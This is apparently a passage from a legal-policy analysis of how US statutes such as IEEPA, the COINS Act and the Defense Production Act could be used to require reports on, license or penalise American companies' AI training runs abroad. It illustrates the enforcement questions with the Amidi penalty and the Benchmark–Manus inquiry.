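Existing law probably lets the President require reports on American companies' foreign training runs, but probably not a safety case for every large run. The 2024 outbound rule rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that Presidents have used mainly for sanctions. A safety duty would regulate what American companies build, so IEEPA may not authorize it.

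### An American run in Britain under IEEPA

The US Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) sets out the conditions for using IEEPA. The President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come largely from abroad. The President may then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

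Suppose the company in the Abu Dhabi example instead rents 100,000 chips from a British operator near London. To impose safety duties on it under IEEPA, the President would have to declare a new emergency, because the statute requires a new declaration for a new threat and the emergency behind the outbound rule concerns technology in "countries of concern". Declaring one would be easy. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis, and in the tariff case the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration at all.

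The foreign threat would be harder to establish because American engineers would design the model and Britain would only house the chips. The President could cite foreign spies who might steal the model from a data center abroad, or foreign criminals who might misuse it. Those dangers would justify security conditions. They would be a weaker reason to make the company show that its model will not evade human control, because the risk of losing control comes from the company's own work.

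The property condition is met because a British company owns the chips. If the developer owned both the building and the chips, the government could still rely on the electricity the developer bought from a British supplier. That would require an even broader reading of the law, but few companies can operate a large data center abroad without some foreign property.

IEEPA also bars the President from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly, with exceptions for some export-controlled material. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A trained model is a computer file, so a developer could argue that the exemption covers sending it back to the United States. The argument is weaker for training, because renting chips is neither importing nor exporting information. A President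 who used IEEPA would therefore do better to regulate the lease and use of the chips than the movement of the finished model.

Even if a court accepted all this, IEEPA would be an awkward basis for a permanent safety system. It could hardly cover an identical training run in Texas on American-owned chips, so the government would need another law for domestic training. IEEPA is better suited to an order stopping a particular foreign run that threatens national security. It also lets the President require records and sworn reports about the transactions it covers, before or after they happen, which could support a notice requirement for some foreign runs.

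### What the tariff decision changes

*Learning Resources*, decided on February 20, 2026, makes a broad reading of IEEPA riskier. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Six of the nine justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. A tariff is a tax, and the majority found that when Congress grants that power, it does so explicitly and with limits.

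A safety duty on AI training would look more like the controls that the Court left alone than like a tariff. The majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. It declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports. IEEPA expressly allows the President to act through licenses, so a ban on renting foreign chips without a license is much closer to its text than a tariff. The decision gives little reason to doubt the outbound rule.

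A U.S. Supreme Court ruling could limit how a training regulator pays for its reviewers. The Court rejected a comparison with a different trade law under which it had once allowed license fees. A charge for each safety case might survive if it covered only the cost of the review, but a charge on foreign training to raise general revenue almost certainly would not.

Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that a statute grants a power of great economic and political significance. The justices saw no exception for emergency laws, and they counted it against the government that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. A developer could make the same argument against using IEEPA to require a safety review of an American company's own product,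 which would also be a new use of the law.

The government could reply that the stakes are far smaller than they were with the tariffs. A safety duty would affect a handful of companies, while the government had told the Court that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion. But a developer could answer that control over frontier AI is a major political question whatever the compliance costs.

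The outcome of a future case is hard to predict because only three justices joined the part of the opinion on major questions. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the tariffs through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that Kagan and some of her colleagues had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases, including one on power plant emissions. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh would have upheld the tariffs. A training duty could conceivably attract votes from both groups, but developers with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have a strong reason to sue.

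### The COINS Act and the Defense Production Act

The COINS Act gives outbound controls a statutory basis that does not require an emergency, but it does not cover an American company's own training run in Britain. The U.S. Department of the Treasury describes a framework of notices and prohibitions for transactions with foreign persons engaged in listed technologies. The Treasury can set the technical parameters for AI and add other technologies, but a transaction must still involve a covered foreign person. If the Treasury listed "large training runs" as a prohibited technology, Americans could not invest in a Chinese company that conducted them, but an American company could still conduct its own in London.

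Congress put the outbound investment provisions in a new title of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for mobilizing American industry for national defense. Section 705 of the same act lets the President obtain information needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. That section has already served as a legal basis for a duty to report AI training.

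President Biden's order of October 2023 used this power to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training activities, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously. Companies with computing clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of the 100,000 chips in the Abu Dhabi example, had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The duty to report on a model depended on who was developing it, so training abroad did not in itself avoid the duty.

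The legal case for the reporting duty was reasonable. A government cannot assess its defense industry without knowing which companies can build the most capable models, and Commerce had long used section 705 to survey industries such as shipbuilding. Critics could object that a survey covers an industry at one point in time, while regular reports on safety tests amount to continuous supervision. The courts never ruled on the question because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had completed its proposed regulation.

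A later President could try the same approach and ask for the location of each planned run. However, section 705 only lets the government gather information, not forbid a run after reading an alarming report. The penalties are also small. Willfully refusing to report carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The maximum fine equals about three minutes of chip rent for the Abu Dhabi run, though the threat of prison might still persuade executives to file.

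The Defense Production Act also lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials for national defense. A President might use that power to claim chips that an American cloud company had promised to a developer. The power would be poorly suited to safety review, because the government would have to want the chips for defense and could not attach a safety condition to the developer's use of them.

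### What Congress would have to add

The simplest change might be to the export control statute of 2018. It already lets Commerce regulate what US persons do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, among other things. Congress could add large AI training runs to that list. Commerce could then require a license for a US person's work on such a run even if no chip, software or other item left the United States. The statute would be a closer legal precedent than IEEPA because it doesn't require a national emergency or a foreign interest in property.

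A short amendment would still leave much for courts to fight over. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so Congress should either define a training run itself or expressly let the regulator do so. Courts also presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A dependable law on foreign training would therefore need to:

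- apply expressly to US persons' training runs anywhere in the world, including in the United States;
- make American parents responsible for runs by foreign companies they control;
- let the regulator refuse permission for a run, or attach conditions to it, under a stated safety standard;
- give the regulator access to the developer's records while a run is under way;
- provide penalties that fit training runs.

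Congress could leave compute thresholds and testing methods to regulations, as it let the Treasury set technical parameters under the COINS Act. The statute should include the power to stop a training run, because developers would be most likely to challenge that power.

A statute would also be more stable. In January 2025, within weeks of the outbound rule taking effect, President Trump told the Treasury to consider whether to modify the program or rescind and replace it, according to Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025). The program survived and will probably expand, but the 2023 reporting duty for AI developers lasted less than 15 months.

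### Penalties and the value of a run

Violations of the outbound rule carry IEEPA's penalties. U.S. Treasury's *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty* explains that the fixed maximum civil penalty rises with inflation. It was $377,700 in 2025, but the Treasury may impose up to twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. The government has ten years to bring a case under IEEPA.

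Under the rule the Treasury Department adopted, a willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The rule also covers people who conspire in a violation or help with one, and the Treasury can refer cases to the Attorney General. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a false statement to the government can bring up to five years in prison, and the Treasury can void a prohibited investment or force the investor to sell it.

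For the purchase of shares, the value of the transaction is usually the price. A training run has no single price. The following figures are for the Abu Dhabi run, using the chip rent and power use assumed earlier and an electricity price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| What counts as the transaction | Value | Maximum penalty at twice the value |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, if the developer owns the chips | $19 million | $38 million |
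| Rent for the first 10 days, if the run then stops | $48 million | $96 million |
| Rent for the full 87 days | $417 million | $833 million |
| A three-year lease on the same chips | $5.3 billion | $10.5 billion |

A developer that owned its chips would face a much smaller maximum penalty than one that trained the same model on rented chips. A long lease could lead to a very large penalty even if the developer used most of the leased capacity for harmless work. Courts could also disagree about whether a payment from an American parent to its subsidiary is a transaction.

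Congress could avoid these disputes by basing the penalty on training compute. The regulator would publish a standard price each year, say $139 million for 10^26 operations, and the maximum penalty would be twice the cost of the training run at that price. For the Abu Dhabi run, the maximum would be about $833 million no matter who owned the chips. A penalty based on the company's revenue, as in the EU AI Act, would also work, but it would hardly deter a new company with investors but no sales. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is roughly the cost of renting the Abu Dhabi cluster for five hours.

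Forced divestment has no good equivalent in AI training. Selling shares in a Chinese lab ends the investor's prohibited relationship, but selling an unreviewed model would give the same model to someone else. During a training run, the regulator could order the developer to stop. After the run, it could order the developer to lock away the model's parameters and bar internal use, sale and further training until the regulator accepted a safety case. A temporary restriction would suit a model that may turn out to be harmless.

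If the developer could not make the case, the regulator could order it to delete the model. The Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it required the photo app Everalbum to delete models built with users' photos. But nobody can easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy. At two bytes per parameter, the two-trillion-parameter model in the Abu Dhabi example would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The American parent would have to certify the deletion, and its executives would risk prison if they lied.

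### Enforcement since January 2025

The outbound program has a small staff and a short enforcement record. The Treasury's new Office of Global Transactions administers it, according to the trade publication Foreign Investment Watch. The office's first director, David Shogren, previously led monitoring and enforcement for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Cooley notes that the outbound team and CFIUS share management. The Treasury therefore had experience finding unreported deals, although with inbound rather than outbound investments.

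On January 17, 2025, about two weeks after the rule took effect, the Treasury published its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025), which explains how it deals with violations. By May it was contacting venture capital and private equity firms. Foreign Investment Watch's *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025) describes questions about particular deals and about whether the investors had considered the rule before investing. Laura Black of the law firm White & Case confirmed that the Treasury was also questioning investors who had filed notices. The Treasury therefore had other sources of information besides the roughly 100 notices it received by October 2026.

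The Treasury issued its first penalty under the outbound investment rule on October 7, 2026. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that a Chinese fund belonging to the American company Amidi had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi is the parent of the organization behind Plug and Play Tech Center, which invests in startups. Amidi did not notify the Treasury, which found the deal through its own market monitoring.

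The fine was more than twice the investment. A penalty based only on value could not have exceeded $184,956, so the Treasury must have relied on the fixed maximum. Diaz Trade Law's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) points out that the current rule has no general minimum transaction size for notices. Even the proposed $50,000 minimum would not have excused Amidi.

The case is encouraging for a training duty in one respect, because the Treasury penalized an American parent for failing to report what its foreign subsidiary did, and an adapted rule would depend on the same power. But the penalty came almost 18 months after the investment, about six times as long as the Abu Dhabi run would last. That delay is tolerable for punishing a missed report but too long for stopping a dangerous run, so a training regulator would need authority to order a pause before it had finished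 investigating.

No forced sale or criminal case under the outbound rule appears to be public. One small penalty is too little evidence to judge how often people violate the rule or how well the Treasury detects violations. CFIUS has a longer record of looking for unreported deals. In 2025 it investigated 90 possible cases, opened 62 inquiries and required filings from nine parties, according to Diaz Trade Law's summary of its annual report. Most of those inquiries did not lead to a compulsory filing, and a regulator of AI training should expect to spend much of its time on activity that turns out to be lawful.

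The same summary reports that lapses in government funding suspended CFIUS's statutory deadlines for more than 120 days in 2025. If the developer in the Abu Dhabi example had no other use for its chips, leaving them idle for that long would cost it $576 million. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the regulator keep its reviewers at work during a funding lapse, perhaps with money from review fees.

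### Benchmark's investment in Manus

The best-known inquiry under the outbound rule concerned Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet, write reports and carry out other tasks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company launched Manus in March 2025. The next month Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect.

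Benchmark did not notify the Treasury. Several law firms had advised that the rule did not cover the deal, as Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports. After other investors criticized the deal publicly, the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rule applied and, if not, why not.

Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that Manus was not a Chinese company. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was a Cayman Islands company with staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and Manus kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies. But a Cayman company can still count as Chinese under the rule's tests for headquarters, place of business and ownership, and Foreign Investment Watch described Manus as having its headquarters in Beijing. To decide whether Manus was Chinese, the Treasury would have needed to know who owned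 the shares and where the managers worked.

The lawyers also argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models. Manus used models from Anthropic and Alibaba, among others, and fine-tuned only some of them. The wrapper argument was the stronger one, because the rule covers an application built on another company's model only if the builder substantially modifies the model. The exception for internal fine-tuning did not apply, since Manus sold its product.

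The outcome could therefore have depended on how much Manus changed Alibaba's models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. If Manus was a Chinese company and had substantially modified a model of that size, the training compute was high enough that Benchmark would have had to report the investment. If Manus had made only minor changes, Benchmark could have been right not to file. An outsider could not tell how much Manus had changed the model by using the product.

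Another difficulty is that a training threshold would not capture progress made without training a new model. Semafor wrote that much of the recent improvement in AI had come from getting models to reason at length while answering, and that Manus might advance that work without training its own model. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, wrote that the agent had shown "emergent capabilities", and he had earlier published open models intended to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

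The Treasury does not appear to have announced how its inquiry ended. After Benchmark's investment, the company closed its offices in China, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says the move let the parent company re-incorporate in Singapore and bypass US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. The move could not have cured any violation in April 2025, because compliance depends on the company's status when the deal closed. But an investigator arriving that autumn would have found the Chinese offices closed and many of the employees gone.

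In December 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion, and this time the Chinese government intervened. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026 and that on April 27 its top economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase. In June, early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

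Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Manus's parent completed a funding round of more than $500 million in October, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Benchmark was not among the investors named. The company was also considering a China-based joint venture that could lead to a Hong Kong listing.

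China's order worked even though Manus had moved to Singapore and an American company owned it. The US inquiry concerned a much smaller investment and a less certain violation, so comparing the two cases does not show which government enforces its rules better. The cases suggest that changing a company's legal home offers limited protection when its founders and backers still have strong ties to the country it left. American developers that moved abroad would keep similar ties to the United States.

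The case gives less reason to think that regulators can check what a company does abroad. Benchmark's investment in Manus was public and controversial, but the Treasury still had to ask Benchmark for an explanation. A developer could keep a training run secret, and people outside the company might not know enough to ask about it. A training rule should therefore require companies that build on someone else's model to record which model they started from, how much compute they added and which data centers they used. The regulator could compare that record with cloud companies' usage logs. Western companies ran the servers Manus used, so American officials might have obtained some of those logs without the Chinese government's help.
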